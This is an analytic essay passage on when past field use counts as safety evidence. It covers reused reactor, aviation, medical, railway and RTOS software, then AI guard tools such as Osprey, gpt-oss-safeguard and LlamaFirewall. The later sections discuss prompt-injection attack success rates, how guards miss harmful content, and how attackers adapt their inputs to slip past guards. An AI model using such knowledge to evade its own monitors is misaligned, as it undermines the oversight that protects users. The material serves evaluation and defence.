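| 4,600 clean demands | Compiled Pascal program, controller, reactors | Evidence about the predecessor only, though engineers can replay the readings |

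A flag means only that someone should check again, since even correcting a comment can change a version number. A missing input is more dangerous than an unnecessary flag. Suppose the company's hazard analysis relied on the Pascal compiler's range checks but listed only the reactor design as an input. The computer would treat the analysis as up to date, although the C program might lack those checks.

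The tracing method would have helped on Ariane 5 only if someone had recorded Ariane 4's trajectory as an assumption behind the decision to leave the horizontal bias unprotected. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tested their tool, so they had no evidence of how often people would record such assumptions.

### Aviation: the old approval and the old record

In aviation, an applicant who wants to reuse approved software starts by reviewing its past use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) tells applicants to look for safety problems in service, mandatory repair orders and open problem reports that could matter in the new installation. They must have a plan to resolve any they find.

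The applicant then checks whether the original approval was strict enough. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could cause a crash, to E, where a failure cannot affect safety. Software that met Level 2 of an older standard is acceptable for Level B but not for Level A. If the original level is too low, the applicant must upgrade the software's development evidence.

If the software passes both checks and needs no changes, its original approval can support the new installation. If it needs changes, the applicant must do a change impact analysis and any verification the analysis shows is needed. A bad record can therefore block reuse, but a good one only lets the applicant continue to the next step.

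Under DO-178C, the current standard, the applicant should not rely on tests of the old object code if a new compiler or new compiler settings produce different object code. A new processor requires repeating the tests of how the software and hardware work together.

The standard also lets an applicant seek some credit for product service history where other evidence is missing. The applicant must show that the past use is relevant and long enough, and that problem reporting worked. This is closer to a proven-in-use argument, but no formula converts flight hours into a software level. The applicant must agree the amount of credit with the certification authority.

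Operating systems did not fit the FAA's usual procedures well. The agency authorises equipment that performs a particular job on an aircraft, and an operating system doesn't do that by itself, as a Honeywell certification manager explains in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005). Developers could reuse their evidence, but they had no standard way to transfer accepted evidence from one company to another.

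The FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004) created a process for reusing a software component without another FAA review of its data. The FAA issues an acceptance letter for the component after approving a product that contains it. Later customers can rely on that letter if the component is unchanged, they stay within the letter's limits, and no new safety concerns arise.

For each objective of the aviation standard, the developer claims full, partial or no credit and lists the assumptions behind the claim. For example, it might assume that the source code, compiler and compiler settings stay the same. A customer who changes the settings loses the credit for every objective that depends on them. Customers may also have to repeat work that depends on their own equipment, such as timing and memory analysis. The developer must give customers its open problem reports and an analysis of how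 the component could harm their systems.

This arrangement would suit the company's Pascal program if another plant wanted to use it unchanged. It would be of little use for the C program, which is a different component, although the company could reuse the requirements and many of the test cases.

### Medical devices: equivalent to what?

American medical device law relies more openly on comparison. Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer compares a new device with a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears the new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe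 and effective as the predicate.

A predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a chain of comparisons can go back decades. If each device has a 95% chance of being no worse than the one before, the chance that ten independent comparisons are all right is only about 60%. The original device's record is then weak evidence about the latest one, even though each comparison looked convincing.

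The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device*, calls for a new submission if a change could create a new risk of significant harm, requires a new or altered safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect the device's clinical performance. If a change only improves cybersecurity or only returns the device to its cleared specification, a written record is usually enough.

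The FDA's guidance does not automatically require a submission when a manufacturer switches compilers or programming languages. The manufacturer must work out what the switch affects and answer the same questions as for any other software change. It must compare the new software with the version the FDA last cleared, not with its own latest release. Otherwise, many small changes, each harmless compared with the previous version, could add up to a device the FDA would not have considered equivalent to the one it cleared.

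Since December 2022, American law has also allowed a manufacturer to get certain changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan.

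Under such a plan, the manufacturer must choose its tests and pass marks before it knows how the new version will perform. This guards against an assessor trying several arguments and keeping the most favorable, a practice Salako and colleagues condemn. The law also limits the chain of comparisons by letting other manufacturers use as a predicate only the version the FDA originally cleared, not versions changed under the plan.

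Two studies compare this system with later recalls. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. In 80 of them (71%), the device had come through 510(k), and in 21 (19%), it had come through the stricter premarket approval process. These figures alone do not show that 510(k) devices are more dangerous, because far more devices go through 510(k).

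*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) made a more useful comparison. It found that 510(k) devices were 6.4 times as likely to have the most serious class of recall if their predicates had had one. Some of this difference may come from the type of device, since a ventilator can fail dangerously in more ways than a thermometer can. Neither study looked specifically at software, but equivalence to a dangerous device is still little reassurance that a new device is safe.

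### Railways: equivalent overall

The French railway rule requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to a comparable existing system, meaning that its total risk must be no higher. An engineer may therefore accept more risk from one hazard in return for less from another. This makes the rule more flexible than a claim about a single program's pfd, but the engineer needs a reliable estimate of every risk in the total.

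European Union Regulation 402/2013 sets out a procedure for changes to railways. The organisation proposing a change first decides whether it is significant, considering how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, whether it can be monitored and reversed, and what other recent changes it adds to. One way to show that the risk of a significant change is acceptable is to compare the new system with a reference system.

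The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and work in similar conditions. The Pascal program would easily meet these criteria as a reference for the C program. But the comparison only supplies safety requirements for the C program, and the engineers still have to demonstrate that it meets them. The Pascal program's record is evidence for the requirements but not for the new code. This is sensible for a translation, because ten years of use have tested the pressure limit and the specification as well as the Pascal program.

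### SafeRTOS: the design survived, the code did not

FreeRTOS is a free real-time operating system for the small processors inside machines and appliances. Richard Barry created it while he worked for the company now called WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, or WHIS, which wanted a version for safety-critical products. WHIS kept what it calls the functional model, meaning how tasks, queues and scheduling work from a programmer's point of view, and redesigned the rest instead of trying to certify the existing code.

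WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Building on FreeRTOS for Safety Critical Applications* (2020) describes how engineers developed SafeRTOS. They put the functional model through a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers how each function could deviate from its intended behaviour and what would follow. They turned the weaknesses they found into requirements and developed SafeRTOS as new software under the IEC 61508 rules for SIL 3. The testing company TÜV SÜD certified it in 2007.

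SafeRTOS differs substantially from FreeRTOS. It offers programmers fewer functions, checks for more errors, and reports the result of most calls. By default, it uses hardware that stops a task from writing outside its own memory. It also requires the application to set aside all the memory in advance, whereas FreeRTOS usually allocates memory for each task as the task starts.

The memory rule shows why years of FreeRTOS use would not have been enough. A thousand products may run for years without exhausting their memory, but the next product may create more tasks and run out. If its designers allocate all the memory in advance, they can check whether it has enough before it ships.

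*Upgrade from FreeRTOS to SAFERTOS*, by WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems (WHIS), similarly explains that FreeRTOS is designed to be fast and small and lacks checks that the HAZOP identified as vital. WHIS sells SAFERTOS, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the available record of use was also poor. By 2007, FreeRTOS had been public for only about four years, and its popularity is usually measured in downloads, which could not have satisfied Route 2S, the proven-in-use route in IEC 61508.

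Each SafeRTOS certificate applies to one type of processor and one compiler version with particular settings, according to *Certification and Standards* by WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems (WHIS). About 80% of the code is common to all variants of a major version, and the rest depends on the processor and compiler. When WHIS prepares a new variant, it reuses the common code and its documents but reruns all the tests on the whole system.

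WHIS uses "pre-certified" to mean that an assessor has certified previous versions of SafeRTOS. A customer who wants an independent certificate for a particular processor and compiler may have to buy one separately.

SafeRTOS comes with about 70 supporting documents, including the HAZOP report, test results and a safety manual that lists the conditions of use. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Design Assurance Pack* also advertises "no in-field safety incidents". As with the Therac-20, the absence of safety incidents does not mean there were no failures. The case for SafeRTOS therefore rests mainly on the documents, with some support from the field record.

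Many customers build prototypes with FreeRTOS and convert them to SafeRTOS when formal development begins. SafeRTOS is not a drop-in replacement, so programmers have to change function calls and memory arrangements. Converting early is wise because any tests run before the conversion were run on a different operating system.

### ThreadX: five old versions with certificates

ThreadX, by contrast, was a commercial real-time operating system with safety certificates before it became open source. Microsoft bought its maker, Express Logic, in 2019, sold the product as Azure RTOS, and later gave it to the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

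Microsoft's announcement of the first open-source release, version 6.4.1, described it as functionally equivalent to Azure RTOS 6.4 and pointed to the billions of devices already using the product. The announcement also listed the versions with safety certificates, all of which were older than 6.4.1.

| Component | What it does | Certified version |
|---|---|---|
| ThreadX | Runs and schedules tasks | 6.1.1 |
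| ThreadX SMP | Does the same on several processor cores | 6.1.3 |
| GUIX | Graphical displays | 6.1.7 |
| NetX Duo | Networking | 6.1.9 |
| USBX | USB connections | 6.1.11 |
| FileX | File storage | None |

The certificates are for demanding uses. The Eclipse Foundation lists SIL 4 under IEC 61508 and the strictest grades for cars and medical software. (WHIS describes SIL 3 as the highest level possible for software alone, so certifiers and vendors evidently disagree about what a component can claim.)

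Before Microsoft gave the FileX code away, it removed support for exFAT, a storage format covered by patents that it did not want to license for free. *FileX Safety Certificate* (Desbiens, 2025), written by the project's leader, reports that the assessor, SGS-TÜV Saar, ruled that this invalidated the certificate, although the rest of the code was untouched. Someone had to analyse and test the result because other code may have relied on what Microsoft removed, even though removing a feature seems safer than adding one. In September 2025, FileX still had no certificate.

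New releases have moved further from the certified ones. Desbiens (2024), in *ThreadX*, planned to certify version 6.4.1 and expected the pace of later certifications to depend on the developers' time and the income from selling certification documents. In April 2026, Desbiens, in *Safety certification of 6.4.x timeline*, still hoped to certify 6.4.1 that year. By then the Eclipse Foundation had released 6.5.0, so certifying 6.4.1 would still leave the newest version uncertified.

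An owner can stay with a certified version, but that has a drawback too. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-103416* (2026) describes a critical flaw in NetX Duo 6.5.1 "and earlier versions" that lets data overwrite the wrong part of memory while the program sets up an encrypted connection. If the certified version 6.1.9 also contains the flaw, its users must choose between a certified program with a known flaw and a repaired but uncertified one. As AI tools find more faults in old code, owners will face this choice more often. A fast impact analysis for small repairs would improve safety more than a certificate that discourages people from installing them.

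The certificates also cover less of an adopter's own build than their names suggest. *Express Logic ThreadX RTOS Safety Certified* reports that the original tests exercised all the generic C code. But an adopter also needs code written for its processor and compiles everything with its own tools, so its version of the program may still be untested.

### When the code is identical

None of this would matter to someone who used ThreadX 6.1.1 without changing it. The source is free to download because the project's MIT licence also covers older releases, as Desbiens confirmed in reply to Bagaporo (2025), in *Clarification on 6.1.1 License*. The adopter would have the source code that the assessor approved, but not everything that made the approval useful.

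The safety manual is the most obvious gap. According to Eclipse Foundation's *Proposal*, the certificates are public, but the documents customers need to certify their own products were Microsoft's property, and customers paid for them separately. The foundation planned to take over the documents and keep charging for their use. *The Eclipse Foundation Launches ThreadX Alliance to Champion the Growth and Sustainability* (Harris, 2024) announced that paying members could read the manuals but would need a further licence to use them for certification.

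According to Eclipse Foundation's *Safety artifacts availability* (August 2024), new adopters could not get the documents until the assessor had transferred the certificates from Microsoft. Customers who already held a Microsoft licence for 6.1.1 could keep using their documents, as Desbiens assured one of them. Two companies could therefore run identical code while only one had usable safety evidence.

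Without the manual, an adopter may not know which settings the assessor assumed. Operating systems for small devices often have many options that programmers set before compiling, and FreeRTOS also lets them insert their own code into its core. One set of source files with twenty independent on/off options can produce more than a million different programs, and even a very large field record will cover only a few of them well.

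Compiling the same source code can also produce different programs. A publisher could remove much of this variation by releasing the compiled program too, with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does. An adopter with the same processor could then confirm it was running the program with the field record. This would work for the company's Pascal program, since another plant could buy the same controllers. It works less well for an operating system, which programmers usually compile together with their own application.

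Publication also makes failures harder to count. Harris cites more than 12 billion devices that have used ThreadX since 1997. If each had run for only 1,000 hours, that would be 12 trillion hours, about 26,000 times as many as a SIL 4 claim needs at 99% confidence. But most people whose thermostat freezes will restart it without reporting the failure to the developers of its operating system. If one failure in a million reached the developers, a log with no failures would rule out only rates above about four failures per ten million hours, which is a SIL 2 figure. The real record also mixes many versions, and the developers have certainly received some reports of faults.

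Developers also have to tell users about newly discovered faults. A commercial supplier can do this because it knows its customers, but someone who publishes free code, including an AI safety tool, often doesn't know who uses it. The FAA's rule that a developer must pass on open problem reports depends on a relationship between developer and user, which downloading the code does not create.

The MIT licence offers the code without any warranty, which leaves the risk with the user. *CRA Due Diligence* (Loungou, 2026) explains that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to check the open-source components in their products with due care and to report any vulnerability they find to whoever maintains the component. The act concerns cybersecurity, so it will not produce a full log of safety failures, but it may restore some of the reporting that is lost when software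 is published.

Someone also has to pay for new assessments. The MIT licence lets anyone build a competing product from ThreadX's code for free, but ThreadX's certificate does not carry over to that product. The makers of one such product, RTOSX KERNEL, obtained their own SIL 4 certificate from SGS-TÜV Saar, according to an announcement in EEJournal.

If the chemicals company published its shutdown program, it could save other plants a great deal of work by releasing more than the Pascal source. Those plants would need the compiled program, its settings, the controller model, the log of all 4,600 demands and a list of known problems. They would also need to know that every reactor had a mechanical relief valve backing up the program.

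## What do field-tested claims for AI safety tools rest on?

Several technology companies have published software they built to keep harmful content out of their own services and AI systems. They usually mention that they use it themselves, which sounds to an adopter like a track record in the field. Discord has said this about Osprey, OpenAI about gpt-oss-safeguard, and Meta about LlamaFirewall.

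Osprey is a rules engine, a program that checks each event on a service against rules people wrote. A rule might label an account as spam if it was registered with a particular email address. gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model, which classifies a text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. LlamaFirewall combines the two approaches.

A rule engine may run for years without a fault while a badly written rule lets spam through every day. A guard model's decisions depend on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and on the policy and settings that each adopter supplies, so changing any of these can change how often it fails.

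### Osprey: published, then put back to work

Discord, a chat service, originally built Osprey around its own databases and internal software. Miller and Ayu describe in *Osprey* how five engineers spent months turning it into something other companies could run. They removed Discord's internal dependencies one at a time, moved its settings into plug-ins, and deployed the changes to Discord's live service as they went. They also extended Osprey, for instance by letting it take events from a free message queue as well as the proprietary one Discord used.

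Osprey was refactored, generalised and published all at once, so little of the original system's field record would normally apply to the new version. But Discord then adopted the open-source version itself, and by December 2025 was using it to handle about 400 million actions a day, such as logins and messages. The new version now has its own field record and doesn't need to rely on the original's.

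That record shows how much the engine ran, but Miller and Ayu, who report 204 types of action and 2,288 rules, give no count of crashes, lost events or late decisions. If Discord had looked for such failures and found none among a single day's 400 million actions, the chance of mishandling an action would be below about one in 130 million at 95% confidence, as long as the actions were independent. They aren't, since one outage would affect millions of actions in a row. Without a failure count, the number of actions is mainly evidence that Discord considers the engine good enough to keep.

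The best evidence from outside Discord comes from the social network Bluesky. Chang reports in *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* that Osprey handles more than 45 million events a day there, with peaks above 5,900 a second. A Bluesky engineer told Chang that there were "no stability issues at all". Bluesky's infrastructure differs from Discord's, so its experience is some evidence that the engine works elsewhere. However, Chang's article is a testimonial on the website of ROOST, the nonprofit that now maintains Osprey, rather than a failure log.

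Even the amount of use is uncertain. ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0* reports more than 50 million events a day "in production environments like Bluesky". Shen, in *Osprey 1.1.0*, gives the same figure for organisations like Bluesky and Discord, although Discord alone reports 400 million. "More than 50 million" is also true of 445 million, but nobody could calculate a failure rate from a total that is uncertain by a factor of nine.

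None of these figures shows how well the rules work. Discord withheld most of its rules and many of the functions they call, because those functions depend on its internal services. Bluesky wrote its own functions and brought over the rules from its previous system. One of those rules labels a new account as a spammer if it comes from certain countries and uses a domain known for T-shirt spam. That rule might catch nearly all the spam or mislabel many honest T-shirt sellers, and Discord's 400 million actions a day are not evidence for either outcome.

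Rules also change much faster than engines. Bluesky writes about 22 rules a month, so if it adds them one at a time, each combination lasts about a day and a half. Discord can send new rules to its servers without redeploying the program. Each new set of rules makes a new version of the system, as with Cloudflare's feature files, even though the engine stays the same. ROOST listed a "shadow mode" for testing rules among its priorities for 2026, which should help teams see what a new rule would do before it affects anyone.

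The engine has also started to change. Version 1.1.0 adds a second runtime, the part of the program that executes the rules, for companies whose software uses a different style of Python. Shen writes that a rule behaves identically on both runtimes, but calls the new one experimental and asks adopters to "tell us what breaks". The original runtime is still the default and the only one that ROOST supports for production. This is sensible, because the existing field record comes from the original runtime and the new one still has to be tested in the field.

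### gpt-oss-safeguard: a relative of the model in service

OpenAI uses an internal guard model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the published models as "an open-weight implementation of an approach we developed internally". This claim is about an approach, and shortening it to "OpenAI's field-tested guard model" would be a mistake because the field record comes from Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI has not released.

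Safety Reasoner checks the output of OpenAI's image generator and its video generator, Sora 2, as they run. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only what they select. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for this kind of safety reasoning.

OpenAI released two text-only models, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, made by further training its gpt-oss models. Adopters supply the policy and decide what to do with the verdicts. The released models therefore differ from Safety Reasoner in their weights, policies and surrounding classifiers, and they can't check images or video.

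OpenAI gives no figures for how often Safety Reasoner fails in production. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) does compare the models on test sets.

| Model | Several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
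| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |

Scores on the first test are so low because a model gets credit only if it matches the reference label for every policy. The other columns report F1, which combines recall (the share of harmful content that a guard catches) with precision (the share of its alarms that are correct).

On the last two tests, the released models scored almost as well as the internal one. But similar scores don't show that the models agree, because two models with the same score can miss different things. On the first test, the larger released model was 5.9 percentage points less accurate than Safety Reasoner, so the two must have given different answers on at least 5.9% of the inputs. For the smaller model, it was at least 8.6%. The true rates of disagreement may be much higher, and OpenAI could easily measure them.

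Safety Reasoner runs behind other classifiers, which also makes its record hard to transfer. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If small classifiers select its inputs, perhaps a fifth of those texts are harmful, and 92% of its alarms will be correct. If an adopter runs the same guard on everything, where perhaps one text in a thousand is harmful, only about 4% of its alarms will be correct, and users would have a much lower opinion of it.

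### LlamaFirewall: one sentence about production

Meta designed LlamaFirewall to protect AI agents, which use a language model to take actions such as browsing the web or writing code. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* describes a policy engine that passes text through several scanners:

- PromptGuard 2 is a small guard model that looks for attempts to override the agent's instructions.
- AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to read the agent's reasoning and judge whether it still serves the user's goal.
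- CodeShield applies rules to find security flaws in code that the agent writes.
- Custom scanners let developers add patterns or prompts of their own.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) has one sentence on the framework's production use, which states that it "is utilized in production at Meta". The abstract also calls AlignmentCheck "still experimental", whereas Meta's *About LlamaFirewall* calls the whole framework "production-ready". Neither source explains which scanners Meta runs, in which products, on how much traffic or with how many failures. The production claim would be true whether Meta used all four scanners everywhere or just one in a single internal tool.

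Chennabasappa also told Help Net Security (*LlamaFirewall*) that the tool's layered strategy draws on Meta's experience with large production systems. That experience comes from building other systems, so it is more a reason to trust the engineers than a record of how this software has performed.

All the published numbers come from tests. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the research, reports results from AgentDojo, a test environment where researchers attacked agents built on ten language models. Attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% of the time with it. PromptGuard 2 alone lowered the rate to 3.3%, compared with 13.7% for the next-best product of its kind. On Meta's private data, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.5% of harmless inputs.

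These results are good, but they depend on the version. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a copy of the card that Meta published with the model, compares three versions on a private benchmark, each with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless English prompts. The original Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks, the main version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%, and a smaller, faster version caught 88.7%. Meta recommends the new model as a drop-in replacement for the old one. The replacement was far better, but an adopter could have learned very little about it from years of experience with the original.

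### How guards perform somewhere else

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports the largest independent test. The test ran 14 guard models on 79,331 prompts from four public collections, and 43,393 of the prompts counted as harmful. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that three of the models caught. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's guard for harmful content, and Qwen Guard is from Alibaba.

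| Source of the harmful prompts | Number | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (requests a model should refuse) | 154 | 83% | 93% | 55% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 103 | 81% | 92% | 100% |
| BeaverTails (examples labelled by people) | 11,553 | 36% | 63% | 95% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (snippets of web text) | 31,583 | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| All | 43,393 | 25% | 33% | 84% |

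The same model weights caught 83% of the harmful prompts in one collection and 20% in another. Anyone who saw only the StrongREJECT results would have badly overestimated how well gpt-oss-safeguard performs on web text and ranked Qwen Guard last instead of first.

The overall recall of 25% probably understates how well gpt-oss-safeguard performs. Almost three-quarters of the harmful prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, where a snippet counted as harmful if its automatic toxicity score was above 0.5. A rude sentence can exceed that threshold without breaking any reasonable policy. The score also averages the toxicity of the snippet and the text that originally followed it, but the guards apparently received only the snippet, so some of the misses may be due to text they were never given. When Harsh and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.7, the model's recall rose to 33%.

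The result also depends on the policies the researchers wrote for the model, and a different policy might have produced a much better or worse score. OpenAI's F1 score of about 80% on ToxicChat did not carry over to this setting, where the same model scored 38%.

Qwen Guard labels a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial, and the adopter decides whether to block the controversial ones. If the adopter blocks them, Qwen Guard catches 84% of harmful prompts, and 69% of its alarms are correct. If the adopter lets them through, it catches only 47%, but 89% of its alarms are correct. This choice moves it from first place among the 14 models to tenth. A field record for Qwen Guard is therefore not much use unless it includes how the service handled controversial prompts.

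PromptGuard 2 shows a similar spread. According to *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for guard models, it caught 97.3% of attacks in one public collection, almost exactly the rate Meta reported. In another collection its F1 score was only 0.235, which means that it missed at least three-quarters of the attacks or that at least three-quarters of its alarms were false. Part of the gap may arise because Meta trained the model to flag only explicit attempts to override instructions, while the second collection may define attacks more broadly.

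Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends training the model further on data from the adopter's own application. This is good advice for catching attacks, but following it gives the adopter new weights that nobody has run in production.

### The same policy in another language

Translating a guard's policy into another language can change its verdicts, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani (2026) wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, each in both English and Farsi. Three language models answered all 60 versions. Three guards then judged each answer twice, once with an English policy and once with a Farsi translation of it.

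One guard, Glider, scored answers from 0 to 4. Changing the language of the policy moved its score by at least two points in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. GPT-5-nano, a small general model that served as the second guard, reversed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases. It rejected 11 of one model's 30 English answers under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one. A human reviewer who speaks both languages rejected none.

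The third guard, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score by that much, but that may only be because it gave nearly everything a high score. The experiment is also small. Pakzad and Nissani were able to run Glider only once, so some of the changes in its scores may be random. They ran GPT-5-nano three times and averaged the results, which makes its figures more reliable.

Glider and GPT-5-nano were both least consistent when judging answers from Mistral Small, so a guard's record may depend on which model it protects as well as on the language. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but only by having it answer exam questions as a chatbot. That test provides little evidence about how it would apply a policy in Farsi.

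Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* illustrates what a tester has to record. The company, which compares AI models, ran a range of guards on 7,232 prompts and published the exact wording it gave each guard. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it wrote a policy with exceptions for harmless mentions of sensitive topics and used it unchanged on all three test sets. It partnered with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards it tested, but states that its analysis was independent. Anyone can repeat the test with the same text, which nobody can do for Safety Reasoner.

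### The same weights on another host

Many adopters will rent a guard from a hosting service instead of running it themselves. None of these tests checks whether identical weights give identical verdicts on different hosts. Artificial Analysis tested no guard on two hosts. It ran every guard on its own servers except OpenAI's moderation service, which is available only from OpenAI.

Some differences are likely. A host may round the weights to save memory, cut off long answers, wrap the text in a different template, choose another level of reasoning effort, or add its own instructions. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to follow system messages over developer messages, so that hosting companies and developers can each control guardrails "at their respective levels". A host could therefore set instructions that override the adopter's policy, and the adopter might not know about them.

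An adopter can measure how often two hosts give different verdicts without waiting for a published study. If each of 3,000 representative prompts gets the same verdict on both hosts, the disagreement rate is below one in a thousand at 95% confidence. Running the prompts twice on one host first is useful because a reasoning model may give different verdicts on the same prompt. Repeating the comparison from time to time is also useful, since a host can change its software without changing the model's name.

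### Harms that nobody records

Most guards have no equivalent of the relief valve that would reveal a missed demand at the chemicals company. Someone who obtains dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to report it, but users may well complain when it refuses an innocent question. A company that adjusts its guard in response to complaints will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about misses, and may gradually make the guard too lenient.

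Bluesky's 100,000 automated enforcement actions a day, which Chang cites as a sign of performance, measure how often the rules acted, but not how many of those actions were right or how many harmful events the rules missed. To estimate the misses, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the events the rules allowed. If they checked 3,000 and found nothing harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand was harmful. At 45 million events a day, that still allows for up to 45,000 misses daily. Lowering the limit to 1,000 a day would require checking about 135,000 events and finding none harmful.

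When a system has several stages, a later stage's log can leave out harmful content that an earlier stage missed. OpenAI's small classifiers decide which texts about biology or self-harm reach Safety Reasoner, so harmful content they overlook doesn't appear in Safety Reasoner's log. If the classifiers caught 95% of the harmful content and Safety Reasoner caught 90% of what reached it, a review of its log would show a detection rate of 90%, but the whole system would have caught only 85.5%.

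Reviewers can also miss failures because the guard's approval looks convincing. Pakzad and Nissani asked three chatbots how long an Iranian in Milan has to appeal a rejected asylum claim. The answers ranged from about 15 to 30 days, and sometimes the same chatbot gave different answers in different languages. The guards could not look up the law but assessed the answers anyway. One verdict described an answer as "clear, actionable, and factual", and a log would record that answer as having passed the check.

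In *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), Pakzad and Nissani describe giving a guard access to tools such as web search. Thirty-five people at a conference compared its verdicts with those of a guard without tools, and the verdicts agreed 90% of the time. In one disagreement, the search revealed a factual error that the guard without tools had missed. Both guards can be wrong when they agree, but this kind of second check can find some misses that the original log would never contain.

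Version 1.1.0 of Osprey writes an audit entry for every rule it evaluates and measures the delay between an event and the rule's response. Neither feature finds a missed harm by itself, but if a victim reports one, investigators can work out which rules ran and whether they ran too late.

### Inputs that respond to the tool

People who want to get harmful content past a guard try to find the inputs it gets wrong and then use those more often, whereas the pressure in a reactor does not adapt to defeat the shutdown program. In its model card, Meta warns that attackers may develop methods specifically to avoid Prompt Guard 2.

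Suppose a guard misses 1% of attacks in its first month. If attackers learn which kinds of attack succeed, and those kinds grow from 1% to 30% of all attacks, the guard will miss 30%, even though its weights, policy and threshold haven't changed. The first month's record then no longer predicts how often the guard fails. A long record is less useful for a guard than for a reactor, because the oldest results describe attacks that people may have stopped using.

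A clean record may mean that nobody has tried very hard to defeat the guard yet. Makers would give more informative evidence by reporting how much effort people had put into doing so. A report that ten specialists spent two weeks on it and found three weaknesses is stronger evidence than a billion ordinary messages.

The attackers also change when the tool moves to a new service. A small gardening forum probably attracts fewer determined attackers than Discord, so a guard first used on Discord could do better on the forum. But a method that works against a widely used public guard may work at hundreds of services, which gives attackers a reason to study it. An adopter can't tell from the maker's record which effect will be larger.

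Rules engines partly solve this problem because their users can respond quickly. Bluesky wrote 13 rules a month with its previous system and now writes 22 with Osprey. Osprey's speed and reliability are valuable for that reason, but they are not evidence that the next rule will work. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for harms that change quickly. Its adopters can also revise their policy without retraining the model, but they then need to test the revised policy.

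### What the makers can fairly claim

The makers have good reasons to publish these tools, and most don't depend on a field record. A small service that can't afford its own safety team might otherwise use something worse or nothing at all. PromptGuard 2 did much better on AgentDojo than the other products compared, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored slightly higher than OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking model in the test with several policies.

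Internal use is also some evidence in a tool's favor. The company has found the tool useful enough to pay for running it, and its engineers have probably fixed the most obvious faults. Discord depends on the same engine that it gives away, so it has a strong reason to keep repairing it. This puts adopters of Discord's engine in a better position than ThreadX adopters, whose certificates cover versions that the developers have moved on from.

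More users also find more faults. Shen reports that investigators at companies using Osprey had to read the source code to see which rules their installation had loaded. The new version lists every rule and flags any that refer to something that no longer exists. Discord's engineers, who wrote the original system, might never have noticed the problem. Ten people made their first contribution to the project in that release.

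This works better for engines than for guards. A crash or a missing feature gets in the user's way, so somebody will report it, but a missed harm may go unnoticed at every company that uses the guard. Publishing a guard also lets outsiders test it. Pakzad and Nissani point out that people outside the companies used to see guards only through unexplained refusals. Harsh and colleagues could measure gpt-oss-safeguard's weaknesses because OpenAI had published it, and nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for Safety Reasoner.

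### A claim that fits its evidence

Imagine a company that runs gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with its own policy and advertises that "our content filter uses safety technology field-tested at OpenAI". Each word is defensible if "technology" means a general approach, but most customers will think that OpenAI has tested this filter in the field. The company could write this instead:

Our content filter uses gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a policy we wrote. OpenAI based the model on an approach it also uses in Safety Reasoner, a different model that checks content in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's announcement does not give Safety Reasoner's failure rate in those products. When OpenAI tested both models with several policies at once, Safety Reasoner labelled 52.2% of the inputs correctly and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b labelled 43.6%. We have not yet measured how much harmful content our filter misses.
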